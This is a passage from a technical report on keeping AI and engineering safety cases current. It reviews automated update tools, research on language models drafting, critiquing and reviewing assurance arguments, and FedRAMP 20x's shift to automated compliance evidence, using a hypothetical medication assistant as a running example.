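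This avoids needless work without requiring anyone to judge the size of the change in advance, as Srivastava's register does. But it works only if the specification captures everything that matters. If the new wording adds cyclists and the specification still covers only pedestrians, ETB will detect no difference and leave the old test results in place.

Engineers still have to write and validate the rules by hand. Sorokin and colleagues found this manageable for simple arguments but expect a full case to need many more goals. They had not yet connected all the tools a complete case would need, and they didn't establish whether individual claims were valid. One connected tool, OpenSBT, searches a simulator for situations in which the parking system fails. In the published code, the program that runs OpenSBT saves any failures it finds and then records the testing claim without checking whether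 there were any. Unless another step checks them, a list of failures could count as support for the claim that the car is safe.

### The Manchester plugin

The nuclear inspection robot described earlier has a plugin, PRISM2GSN, that rewrites part of the argument. Abeywickrama and colleagues built it at the University of Manchester and described it in November 2025. It uses PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities from a mathematical model, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. Engineers list the properties they want to check in a file. Each time someone saves the file, the plugin runs PRISM and writes a new GSN argument with one goal per property, each linked to its formula and its result.

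The only trigger the team describes is saving the property file. The model is in a separate file and includes a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move. If an engineer raised that figure to 3% and saved only the model, the argument would apparently keep the old result until someone saved the property file again.

People have to link the results of the second checker, FDR4, by hand. They also have to label the assumptions a live monitor should watch and estimate how much work it would take to replace each piece of evidence. They add these labels and estimates after the plugin has generated the argument, and the team does not explain how to keep them when the plugin regenerates it. Automated change impact analysis is future work.

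### Rebuilding the text or checking the reasoning

A newly generated argument can contain current results and still be invalid. Suppose C1 rests on two claims, one about tablets and one about liquid medicines, and the new retrieval index adds inhalers. A tool that rebuilds the text could repeat both tests and write two well-supported claims, but those claims would no longer support a conclusion about all medicines. To detect this, software has to compare the types of medicine in the index with the types the claims cover.

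A formula can also fail to match its description. One of the robot's properties is described as guaranteeing that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode, in which the robot slows down. But the formula checks whether warning-level radiation and Caution mode are certain to occur together at least once. Even a perfect controller could fail this check, because the robot may encounter no such radiation during a mission. Yet a mission in which the controller responded to one warning and ignored the next would satisfy the formula. Running PRISM again doesn't correct the mismatch.

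*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that checks some of the reasoning as well as the evidence. It works on reasoning steps that engineers built from formal templates. Each template includes a condition that makes the step valid, such as that the listed cases cover every possibility.

After a change, the software first works down from the top claim, updating references to the changed system and testing whether each step of the argument still meets its condition. It then works back up from the evidence and marks each claim "reuse" if its support still holds, "revise" if it doesn't, or "recheck" if the software can't determine which. A parent claim takes the worst result among the step that supports it and the claims beneath it. From worst to best, the results are "revise", "recheck" and "reuse". If the original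 case was fully supported and the checks on individual pieces of evidence are correct, a "reuse" at the top means that the updated case is also fully supported.

The team tested this on a product line of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients and differ in their optional features. The top claim was that a pump stops delivering the drug as soon as an alarm goes off. A search of the design finds every alarm, and the argument has one claim for each. A single safety case covers all the pumps and records which claims apply to which features.

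The team then added a feature that lets users program the infusion, which came with a new alarm, and extended the visual display to show past infusions. By their count, the number of valid combinations of features rose from 20 to 25. The results differed between pumps:

| Pumps | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existing combinations without a display | Reuse | The change did not affect them |
| Existing combinations with a display | Recheck | The old proof may not cover the extended display |
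| New combinations with programmable infusion | Revise | The new alarm has no claim |

The first result is unsurprising, because those pumps had not changed. The last is more useful, because the software detected that a claim was missing, which rerunning the old proofs would not have revealed. It detected this because the template required a claim for every alarm in the design. It would not have found a hazard that the design left out.

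A parent always takes the worst result beneath it, so C2 would lose its support if just one route failed. The software also treats claims that don't refer to the system's design as never going stale, including an expert's opinion that a formula correctly expresses a requirement. Murphy and colleagues wrote the small pump case themselves, check the templates by hand, and say that the method needs testing with engineers in industry.

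If engineers wrote a step by hand, the software marks it and everything beneath it for rechecking. The medication assistant's case has no formal templates, so a person would have to recheck the whole case after a new model arrived.

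## Using language models to draft, criticise and update safety cases

Language models can read a hand-written safety case without formal templates, so researchers have tried them on four tasks. The tasks differ in the model's input and in the harm a mistake can do.

| Task | Input | Output | A harmful mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | System documents, often with a standard argument pattern | Claims, reasoning and links to evidence | A fluent argument with evidence under the wrong claim |
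| Proposing defeaters | A claim or a whole argument | Reasons to doubt it | Missing the doubt that matters most |
| Reviewing | A finished case and a list of criteria | Faults, suggested repairs and a score | A good score for a faulty case |
| Updating | The case and a description of a change | The claims that the change affects | Leaving out an affected claim, which nobody then rechecks |

### Drafting an argument

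A draft usually starts from an argument pattern, a reusable template with gaps for details such as the system's name and its hazards. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could fill in such a pattern. Apollo is an open-source self-driving system, and they first wrote a 38-element safety case by hand for the part that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go. They then asked GPT-4o to recreate the case five times with each of two prompts.

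The short prompt contained only a request for a safety case for that component. The long one added the pattern, an explanation of the notation, a worked example from another system and information about Apollo, including documents from the manual work. Software then scored how close each draft was in meaning to the hand-written case, with 1 as the maximum. The average score was 0.21 with the short prompt and 0.82 with the long one.

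Before GPT-4o wrote anything, people had done much of the difficult work by identifying the hazards and deriving the safety requirements included in the long prompt. The prompt also added several kinds of information at once, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

Similarity to a hand-written case is a poor measure of safety. If a draft of C2 claimed that the medication assistant's filter catches "at most 90%" of dangerous answers instead of "at least 90%", it would differ from the original by only one word. The hand-written case can also be wrong. The requirements behind the Apollo case limit the average error in predicted positions to 0.001 metres. A millimetre seems impossibly strict for predicting a pedestrian's path, but a draft that copied the figure would score better than one that questioned it. Odu and colleagues acknowledge that Apollo's developers had not reviewed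 the hand-written case.

A draft also has to connect its parts correctly. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compared cases that GPT-4o generated in two earlier projects with human-written ones for the same systems. The generated cases recovered 99% of the human-written nodes in one collection and 75% in the other. Agreement on the links between nodes was much lower, with F1 scores of 0.18 and 0.50 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of generated links that are correct with the share of correct links that the model generated.

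Both results call for caution. The published formula for node recovery pairs human-written nodes with generated ones to maximise total similarity, but it sets no minimum similarity for a pair. If there are enough generated nodes, every human-written node gets a partner, even an unrelated one. The figures look consistent with this, since average text similarity was only 0.04 and 0.11, and the 75% comes from the collection where generated cases were shorter than human ones, with 17 nodes on average against 24.

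The link scores don't measure drafting directly either. The earlier projects had published only the text of the generated nodes, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o infer the links in a later step. A model that wrote the nodes and links together might do better or worse. Wrong links would still be serious. For example, a draft could contain every claim and piece of evidence in the medication assistant's case but support C1, the claim about the model, with E2, a test of the filter, which is a different program.

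Some tools also need the claims as formulas. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, had Google's Gemini Pro convert 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form with a subject, a verb and an object. The meaning changed or disappeared in 36 of them, about 13%. For example, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities".

Translating the formulas back into English exposed many of these losses, but it can miss others. One original phrase, "Threat assessment by system architecture", has no verb. If the model turned this into a claim that the assessment is adequate, when the author meant only that someone had done one, the back-translation would repeat the mistake and could look reasonable.

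### Proposing defeaters

Language models are better suited to finding reasons to doubt a claim, known as defeaters, because a person can discard a bad suggestion. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time, with no other information about the system, and asked for all the claim's defeaters. They used two cases: one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, with 61 claims and 103 known defeaters, and one for a small drone's battery, with six claims and 20 known defeaters.

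In both cases, GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the known defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 entirely, fewer than 15% of the total. Many of these were doubts about an unstated assumption. For instance, one collider claim depends on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal, and the missed defeater was that this might be the wrong signal to monitor.

The model also suggested five defeaters for the drone battery that the team had overlooked but considered reasonable. One was that the drone might use extra power dodging birds, which sometimes attack drones. The test measured how many known defeaters the model found, but not how many useless suggestions engineers would have to read to find them. Gohar and colleagues report that some suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as doubts about budget constraints.

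*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes a method for generating defeaters and evaluates it in two studies. In one, three reviewers assessed 171 generated defeaters. About 52% gave concrete details of what was wrong, where and why, and about 5% were beyond repair, for example because they were irrelevant or incoherent. In the other, eight practitioners used the method on assurance cases and added about 32% of its suggestions to the cases. About 23% of the defeaters in that study came only from the practitioners and 30% only from the model, so each found problems the other missed.

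If a model proposed three defeaters for each of 500 claims, an engineer who spent two minutes reading each defeater would need 50 hours. At the practitioners' rate of about 32%, the engineer would keep about 480 of the 1,500.

Viger argues that a false defeater creates false doubt, not false confidence, so it makes engineers overcautious instead of putting anyone in danger. This is true of a single suggestion, but a long list can still create false confidence if engineers take it to mean the search is complete.

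Bloomfield tried a way to estimate how many defeaters a search has missed, borrowed from counting fish. A biologist catches and tags some fish, releases them and later makes a second catch. If few of the second catch have tags, the lake must hold many more fish. With two models searching for defeaters, the estimate is

total = (number from model A × number from model B) / number found by both.

If one model finds 20 defeaters and the other finds 30, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 50. Together they have found 38, so about 12 remain to be found. When Bloomfield applied the method to lists from ChatGPT and Gemini Pro, a list of 40 defeaters gave an estimate of about 70.

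Bloomfield calls these numbers speculative. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, but models with similar training data will tend to find the same defeaters, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too small. If the models above had 18 defeaters in common instead of 12, the estimate would fall to about 33 and only one or two defeaters would seem to be missing. Bloomfield also found that the models missed what he considered the key defeater, although they identified its general class.

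### Recording what happened to each defeater

After engineers have dealt with a defeater, somebody maintaining the case may need to know who raised it and why the team considered it resolved. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for this. They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria, such as recording the contributors' expertise and any risk that remains after a repair. The form groups the answers under six questions. A short version for the medication assistant might look like this:

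```
status  Open
what    E1 may be wrong: graders may have missed overdoses
        from combined medicines
why     C1 could be false even though E1 contains no dangerous answers
who     Suggested by a language model (name and version),
        confirmed by a pharmacist
when    Whenever a grader does not know the patient's other medicines
where   Questions from people who take several medicines
how     Regrade 100 such answers with a drug-interaction checker
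```

If a model made the suggestion, the "who" field lets a reviewer allow for that model's known weaknesses. A pipeline can use the "when" field to determine which events should reopen the question.

A completed card can also reveal a weak repair. In the team's drone example, the software that combines several sensors can switch between "avoid" and "ignore" when the sensors disagree, for instance because of radar clutter or a partly hidden object. The listed repair keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which may help with glare but doesn't address radar clutter.

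The team tried the cards on the drone and on a circuit made of DNA, and published twelve more examples. It has yet to run studies with users, and the paper includes no tests of language models. The team also warns of "defeater hacking", which means recording many trivial doubts and omitting the serious ones to make the case look robust. A language model would make this easier, since it can produce a hundred trivial doubts in minutes.

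### Reviewing a finished case

A reviewer has to judge the whole case, not just raise questions about it. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had four models review four published cases against the criteria in the GSN standard. The criteria cover whether a reader can follow the argument, whether it is correctly structured, clear and complete, and whether the evidence is convincing. Using three prompt styles and five repeats, they generated 960 reviews.

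One member of the team then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on three qualities. Informativeness means that the review explains its findings concretely, coherence that it avoids invented facts, and usefulness that it would help the case's author. These are the averages for the prompt that included step-by-step instructions and an example review:

| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
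|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

Every model scored highest on informativeness and lowest on usefulness, so a detailed review can be of limited help. An overall average would hide the gap between the two scores.

The models invented some faults and missed others. In the safety case for an infusion pump, two goals had the same label, G3. Only one of them lacked support, but Gemini reported that both did. All four models sometimes missed duplicate labels and goals without evidence. Software like AdvoCATE already finds every goal without evidence, so a language model is the wrong tool for that part of the review. The models also criticised cases for relying on outside documents they had not been given.

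The models also scored the cases themselves. Yu and colleagues found that agreement between the models was close to what would be expected by chance, with Fleiss' kappa ranging from −0.16 to 0.15, even though the models' average scores were all between 2.5 and 3.75. If an operator released the medication assistant only when a model scored its case 3 or better, the decision could depend on which model the operator had chosen.

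The study can't show what share of real faults the models found, because nobody had a complete list of the faults in these cases. The ratings measure how good the reviews seemed to one expert. A review could be informative, coherent and useful but still miss a fault that makes the case invalid.

### Updating a case after a change

Very few studies have tested language models on updating safety cases, which is the most important task for a living safety case. Viger describes a method in which an engineer gives the model background on the case, a description of the change and the change's intended result. The model lists the affected nodes with reasons, and the engineer edits the case by hand.

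Language models are attractive because they can use the meaning of the text as well as the recorded links. E2's record omits its dependence on the old model, but a language model might detect that dependence if E2's description identifies who wrote the test answers.

Viger has so far reported only a preliminary evaluation. The method worked for tightly constrained changes, such as correcting typing errors or replacing one argument pattern with another throughout a case. Ordinary search-and-replace could handle some of these. An evaluation on a wider range of changes was under way in May 2025. The Apollo team skipped this stage because it lacked the driving and simulation data it needed. Murphy and colleagues list earlier attempts to find affected parts of a case with machine learning or language processing, but those don't show how well a current general-purpose model would do.

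Viger's argument about false doubt doesn't apply to this task. Engineers use the list of affected claims to decide which claims they don't need to recheck, so an omission creates the false confidence that he wants to avoid. They could limit this risk by letting the language model add claims to the list that dependency-tracking software produces, but never remove any. The model could then create unnecessary work, but it couldn't cancel a check that the recorded links require.

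### The objection from NASA

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Graydon and Lehman, safety researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center, looked for evidence that language models can effectively produce or assess assurance arguments. They found 14 works on the subject. Only eight described a study of efficacy, and they conclude that none of these studies demonstrated it.

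Four of the works asked a model questions about the notation, such as how many kinds of element it has. The answers are in online manuals, and a person who knew them all could still write a bad safety case. Six tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. Those examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model might have been repeating what it had seen. They were also small and academic, and left out much of what real certification requires.

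The concern about training data applies less to two of the studies above, because Gohar and colleagues had recently written the drone battery case themselves, and Odu and colleagues wrote the Apollo case for their experiment. Both cases are small, though, and the long Apollo prompt contained much of the material that GPT-4o had to reproduce.

Graydon and Lehman's second argument is that supervising a model's output is a different task from writing, and nobody knows how well people do it. An engineer who writes C2 has to ask what the filter test tested, but one who approves a draft of C2 can read a sensible sentence, see a link to E2 and move on. To justify automation, researchers therefore have to measure the mistakes that people and the model make together, not just the mistakes people make when they write safety cases themselves.

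They also doubt that the savings are large, because thinking is the hard part and a model mainly saves typing. C3, "Real questions resemble those tested", is five words long, but most of the work was realising that the case needed it and deciding how to check it. If models are useful because they have learned common patterns of argument and doubt, engineers could perhaps get much of the benefit from a good set of patterns and a checklist of defeaters.

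The best reply is that people can keep writing the case and use a model as a critic, so that engineers still do the thinking. Viger's user study supports this, since the model found defeaters that the practitioners had missed. But the study doesn't show that a model is better than a checklist. For example, all five of the new drone defeaters are ways for a flight to use more power than planned, and an ordinary hazard analysis might have found them too.

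### What people learn by writing the case

Bloomfield, who helped to develop Assurance 2.0, adds that even a perfect draft might be a bad idea, because British nuclear regulators treat a safety case partly as a way for an organisation to show that it understands its own system. People gain some of that understanding by struggling to write the case. If a model writes it for them, the operator may have a good safety case that nobody there can explain.

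Only some of the effort that goes into a safety case teaches people about the system. The medication assistant's safety lead learns something by working out why a filter test that used the old model's answers no longer supports C2, but not by searching six folders for the latest version of the test report. Automating the search would save time with little loss of understanding, so Bloomfield recommends assessing automation's effect on understanding separately from its effect on efficiency.

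Some of the problem remains when engineers use a model as a critic. Bloomfield found that discussing defeaters with ChatGPT and Gemini helped build understanding, but was also "somewhat addictive" and could displace thinking. An engineer who spends an afternoon sorting 200 suggestions may never think of an important question that isn't among them.

### Old models and missing tests

The named models in these experiments, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, all date from 2025 or earlier. Even the 2026 study by Ikhwantri and Marijan analysed output from GPT-4o. The error rates describe these older models and shouldn't be used to predict how a current model would perform. Newer models may well miss fewer duplicate labels and follow formatting instructions more reliably.

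Other problems depend less on the model's ability. No reviewer can judge a test report it hasn't received. A stronger model may make supervision harder, because its remaining mistakes will be rarer and more plausible. Graydon and Lehman's prediction that models will struggle with unusual cases needs retesting, but their questions about supervision and cost still apply.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these experiments with 2026 models. There seem to be no results on how often such models miss an affected claim after a realistic change, how many planted faults they find in a full-sized case, or how well engineers catch the remaining mistakes.

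### Designs that limit mistakes

One common safeguard is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the project's documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model with instructions to rely on them and cite them. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) applies retrieval and AI agents to an industrial case under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products.

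When a model cites its sources, software can reject any claim that cites a nonexistent document. Checking whether the cited passage supports the claim is harder, because a genuine citation can still point to irrelevant evidence. Retrieval can also miss a report that contradicts the argument, and a model restricted to the retrieved passages then can't mention it.

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller design for medical devices. Each suggestion from the model becomes a "source-linked safety item", whose record includes the suggested statement, the exact versions of its source documents, its assumptions and any warnings from automatic checks. An expert then accepts, rejects, edits, merges or splits the item and records the reason.

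They give the example of a software change to an infusion pump that alters how it detects a blocked tube. The system would retrieve the related requirements, test results, complaints and earlier expert decisions. The model might suggest that a slower alarm could leave a patient with too little medicine. An automatic check might flag this as a possible duplicate of an existing hazard, and an expert might merge the two but note that the slower alarm is a new cause. The next time the alarm software changes, the system could find this record and flag the change for a new review.

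The design is still a proposal, which the team plans to build and evaluate. In its review of 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, with a search updated in May 2026, the team found 14 on assurance cases and defeaters. Nine of these relied mainly on prompting and only two on retrieval. Studies across the field mostly used fixed system descriptions, which can't show whether a method keeps up with changes to the system.

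Filtering the suggestions first could also leave people fewer to read. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes a classifier, trained on experts' judgements, that grades the kind of defeaters Viger's method generates. A filter that grades familiar doubts higher might discard unusual ones such as the bird attack, so an operator should check a sample of the rejected suggestions.

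Bloomfield's research also includes a tool that assembles the argument using logic instead of a language model. Engineers supply the top claim, the evidence and a set of "theories", which are general rules for when one kind of claim follows from others. Reviewers can then concentrate on whether the theories are valid and relevant, although they also have to trust the tool and the translation of claims into logic.

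### A study that could settle the dispute

Gangopadhyay and colleagues plan to compare a plain prompt, a prompt with retrieval and their full design, using devices whose documents are unpublished or newly written. Experts would prepare reference analyses in advance. The measures include how much of the reference analyses each method covers, how many statements lack support in the documents, how many are duplicates and how long experts need to review the results.

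This would deal with the problem of training data, but all three methods use a language model. To answer Graydon and Lehman, a study also needs one group of engineers who work unaided and another who use patterns and a checklist. Organisers could assign engineers to the groups at random and plant known faults in a realistic case, such as evidence under the wrong claim or a test that covers only adults. Some faults should be in the model's drafts and suggestions, to measure how well people supervise it. The recorded time should include preparing prompts and checking output.

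A second stage could test updating and understanding. The organisers would take the tools away, announce a change to the system and ask each engineer which claims to reopen and why. If the group that had used a model found more planted faults in the first stage but gave worse answers in the second, Bloomfield's concern would be justified. The organisers could also give the same change to the model and count the affected claims it missed.

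Such a study would need many more than eight engineers. Suppose unaided engineers find 60% of the planted faults and the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 75%. If all attempts to find a fault were independent, each group would need about 150 attempts, or 15 engineers with ten faults each. But a good engineer tends to find most of the faults, so one engineer's attempts are correlated. With a modest correlation of 0.1, each group would need about 29 engineers, or 87 in total to compare unaided work, a checklist and a language model.

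## Cybersecurity's experience with automated compliance evidence

Since 2025, the US government has been moving its security approvals for cloud services from written documents to automatic checks. Like AI products, cloud services change often, so written evidence about them soon goes out of date.

### Approval on paper

Before a US federal agency can use a computer system, a senior official must accept the system's remaining security risk and issue an authorisation to operate. The official relies on an assessment of the system's controls, which are safeguards such as encryption, access rules and backups. Agencies draw the controls from a shared catalogue, SP 800-53, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

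The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets agencies share this work for cloud services. In its older process, Rev5, a cloud company describes its controls in a system security plan, an outside firm audits them, and an agency decides whether to authorise the service. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) reports that the plan often runs to 800 or 1,000 pages or more. The audits are annual, so if the plan shows a firewall's settings in January and an engineer changes them in February, the auditors may not look at them again until the following January.

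The process was also slow. By mid-2024, FedRAMP had authorised fewer than 350 services in ten years, and more than 75 others were waiting for its review (FedRAMP, 2025).

### Compliance-as-code, OSCAL and continuous authorisation

Compliance-as-code means writing requirements as automatic checks and recording the results in machine-readable form. For example, a company can replace the statement "We encrypt all stored files" with a program that lists every storage area, reads its encryption setting and reports any that are unencrypted. The program can run after every change.

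The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is NIST's set of data formats for security compliance information. It has separate formats for the catalogue of controls, the selection that applies to a system, the description of how the system meets them, and the assessment results. Every control has an identifier, so software can trace a failed test to the control it concerns.

OSCAL makes documents easier to process but doesn't make them accurate. A company could convert its 1,000-page plan to OSCAL and still describe its firewall as it was last January. When FedRAMP proposed its new process in April 2025, it noted that the law requires it to automate security assessments and reviews. It argued that automatically producing and reviewing documents would not be enough.

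The Defense Department changed how it authorises systems as well as how it gathers evidence. Under a continuous authorisation to operate, described in a February 2022 memo, a team can keep releasing updates without seeking a new authorisation each time. In return, the team has to monitor its controls continuously, actively defend the system against attacks and secure its software supply chain. The responsible official can withdraw the authorisation if the risk becomes too high. For the medication assistant, the safety lead would approve the pipeline once and then let through any prompt edit that passes. A fault in the pipeline could affect every later release.

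### FedRAMP 20x step by step

FedRAMP 20x, announced in March 2025, is the replacement for Rev5. It has four classes of certification. Class A is a new entry level, and B, C and D roughly correspond to the old low, moderate and high levels. A Class C application goes through five steps:

1. The company starts from the Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of security outcomes. One is that "modifications to the cloud service offering are logged and monitored".
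2. It writes automatic checks for each indicator. FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two per indicator for Class C and four for Class D. For Class B, it only recommends having at least one.
3. It assembles a machine-readable package in JSON, a common data format. The package has to show the state of the service as the company checked it within the previous seven days.
4. An independent assessor examines the service and the checks. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) tells assessors to look at the technical measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not just at documents or screenshots.
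5. FedRAMP certifies the service, and each agency then makes its own decision about using it. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that the word "authorization" had led many people to believe, wrongly, that FedRAMP was accepting the risk for the whole government.

The assessor must check separately whether the company has done what it documented (verification) and whether this has the intended effect (validation). A firewall rule may be in place, for example, but fail to block the traffic it was meant to stop.

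### One indicator from requirement to result

Suppose the medication assistant's operator wants to sell the service to a federal health agency and applies for Class C. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) calls for secure passwordless login where feasible, and otherwise for strong passwords with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication (MFA).

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, such as a code or a physical key. A code sent by text message isn't phishing-resistant, because an attacker can collect it through a fake login page and use it on the real site. A hardware security key prevents this attack because it responds only to the real site.

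The operator turns the indicator into a rule for each account:

pass = passwordless, or (strong password and phishing-resistant second factor).

This rule leaves out the words "where feasible". Software can't easily judge whether someone could have used a passwordless method, so a person has to approve each account that relies on the second option.

The first check reads the settings of all 120 staff accounts every hour. It finds that 112 are passwordless and six have a strong password with a security key, which the safety lead has approved. The other two belong to contractors who can still log in with a text-message code, so the indicator fails. An engineer changes the two settings, and all 120 accounts pass.

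The second check reviews each day's successful logins and finds one from an emergency administrator account that used only a password. The account was set up directly with the hosting company, so it was missing from the list of 120. The first check was correct for every account it read, but its result didn't cover the whole service. Similarly, a test suite can pass when the job with the children's questions never starts. The operator adds the account to the list and gives it a security key, and the result is now 121 out of 121.

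A simplified entry in the package might look like this:

```
indicator    KSI-IAM-APM
measures     settings of every account; method used in every login
cycle        hourly; daily
result       121 of 121 accounts pass
history      daily results for up to a year
verified     account list matches the staff and hosting systems
validated    a test login with a text-message code was refused
assessor     read the code of both checks; repeated the test login
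```

This resembles the evidence record for E1 but includes a history. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires Class C providers to include daily results for up to a year, where available, so an agency can see that the indicator failed last week and how long the repair took.

FedRAMP's draft rules from May 2026 also require agencies to review the provider's configuration guide and set their own security settings. If the agency lets its nurses log in with a password alone, the operator's perfect result doesn't protect their accounts.

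Requirements can change as well as systems. In the pilot, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2025) had a separate indicator requiring phishing-resistant MFA for all users, which FedRAMP has since merged into the indicator above. A login code sent by email is passwordless but easy to phish, so it would have failed the old indicator. Under the merged one, the result depends on what counts as a "secure" passwordless method. The operator has to reread the requirement after such a change, because the old automated check may no longer test the right thing.

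### Where FedRAMP stood in late 2026

FedRAMP released its Consolidated Rules for 2026 in June, and its *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that 20x was no longer just a pilot. The rules contain 46 indicators, down from 60, mostly because of reorganisation. According to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), ten indicators became ordinary certification rules, four on training became one, and the MFA indicator was merged. More than 150 other rules also apply.

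The official list marks five of the 46 as optional. Anecdotes, a compliance software vendor, explains that these five are optional for Class B, while all 46 apply to Class C. Another vendor, Bright Defense, says in *FedRAMP 20x Reshapes Federal Cloud Certification* that Class C companies have to update their packages at least every two weeks.

The main dates come from FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*, with two exceptions. The December deadline comes from *Time for a Change*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, and the last date combines information from two FedRAMP pages.

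| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 4, 2026 | Companies can start adopting the new rules |
| August 3, 2026 | Applications open for 20x Class A |
| August 31, 2026 | Applications open for 20x Classes B and C |
| December 7, 2026 | Deadline for adopting the rules on detecting and reporting vulnerabilities |
| January 1, 2027 | The rules become mandatory, with some grace periods |
| June 11, 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting applications for new Rev5 certifications |
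| December 31, 2028 | The 2026 rules end; existing Rev5 certifications stay active until at least this date |

FedRAMP has not set an end date for existing Rev5 certifications, though it indicated before finalising the rules that the date would probably be no later than 2029. Until then, their holders have to replace Word and Excel templates with JSON or, in some cases, OSCAL.

Few services have completed the full process. Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* on November 3 that the AI company Perplexity had received the first full Class C certification. Seven Class A certifications had also been granted, and nearly 100 products had begun the process. Other services, including ChatGPT, held certifications from the pilots. No service yet had a full Class B certification or any 20x Class D certification.

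Automatic checks are optional for Class A, which relies on an earlier audit under another framework. The rules therefore required these checks for only one of the eight full certifications in Will's count, Perplexity's.

### What the pilots showed about time, cost and security

Teuscher, who had earlier worked for a compliance software vendor, led several submissions to the first pilot in 2025, when there were 51 requirements to validate. Teuscher reports that the work took one or two full-time engineers, who used AI tools and built on evidence from previous audits. The paper concludes that 20x reduces time and cost, but it gives no figures for either and does not compare the work with that for a similar service under Rev5.

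The most useful lesson is that a design change can save compliance work by reducing the evidence needed, rather than by speeding up its collection. Teuscher's team normally ran its vulnerability scanner on a server, but for the pilot it found a way to run the scanner in a container, a self-contained software package. The team then had no server operating system to patch or document.

A comparison of FedRAMP's authorisation speed in 2024 and 2026 would wrongly credit some of the improvement to automation. In June 2025, FedRAMP (2025) reported that authorisation was taking 30 days or less from submission, and that it had authorised 104 products so far that fiscal year, up from fewer than 50 a year. This improvement happened under Rev5, before the first 20x pilot authorisations in late July. It followed a decision to move nearly all of FedRAMP's staff to the backlog, as FedRAMP (2025) later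 described.

The first pilot created its own backlog. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, 26 companies submitted complete packages, and FedRAMP finished reviewing 13 of them during the pilot. The packages ranged in quality from extremely high to "terribly confusing". The largest group of submissions was for products such as compliance tools, whose makers have a commercial interest in automated compliance.

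The second pilot had 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP (2026) found that reviews went faster when packages used consistent data formats, when companies clearly defined what counted as a failure, and when assessors had reviewed the checks' code. It didn't publish how much time these practices saved. Assessors liked the collaborative approach but were unsure how deeply and widely to test.

There is even less evidence about security itself. In its recap of the first pilot, FedRAMP claims that the approach improved "confidence and overall security", but gives no measurements of either. One way to measure the effect on security would be to introduce the same harmless misconfigurations into services under Rev5 and 20x, and record how long each process takes to find them.

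FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot-certified products widely, but acknowledges that it lacks the data to demonstrate this.

### What carries over to AI safety

A shared format would help AI developers as it helps cloud companies, because a reviewer could use the same software to read evidence from many of them. SACM already offers a format for safety cases but has spread slowly, whereas FedRAMP can require its format for certification.

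FedRAMP's rules on fresh evidence also allow for some tests taking longer than others. The company's own checks must be no more than seven days old when it applies, whereas the independent assessment can be up to three months old. If the assessment is between three and nine months old, an assessor can update it by reviewing only what has changed. The medication assistant's operator could similarly repeat the 600 questions every week and the dose-measuring study with parents once a year, with a review of changes in between. But an operator that rents its model may not know what has changed, and the review would depend on knowing this.

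Assessing the checks themselves may be the most valuable practice to copy. For E1, an assessor could read the code that counts the answers, look for topics the questions miss, and give the graders answers with known errors. This would test whether the result "0 dangerous out of 600" is reliable.

### Settings and behaviour

The comparison with AI is weaker for the results. If software reads the login settings of all 121 accounts and all of them pass, there is no sampling error, so every account meets the rule at that moment unless the list is incomplete or the check is faulty. According to FedRAMP's rules for assessors, many modern services with effective automation don't need to use samples.

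If the medication assistant answers 121 questions safely, the 95% upper bound on its rate of dangerous answers is still about 2.4%, because the public can ask countless other questions. Building a daily history of E1 would also take pharmacists about ten hours of grading a day, at a minute per answer, while the login check can be repeated daily with almost no effort.

Cybersecurity has to sample behaviour too. Settings can show that every employee has a security key, but not whether an employee would give an attacker access over the phone. And some parts of an AI safety case concern settings, which software can check in full:

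| Claim about the medication assistant | How to check it | Similar claim in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer goes through the filter | Read the configuration and all the logs | Every account uses MFA |
| Fewer than 0.5% of the model's answers are dangerous | Grade a sample | Few employees fall for phishing |
| Real questions resemble those tested | Audit a sample and judge the differences | Real attacks resemble those in the security test |

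Compliance-as-code is well suited to the claim in the first row. It can organise the evidence for the other two claims, but reading the system's settings can't establish either of them.

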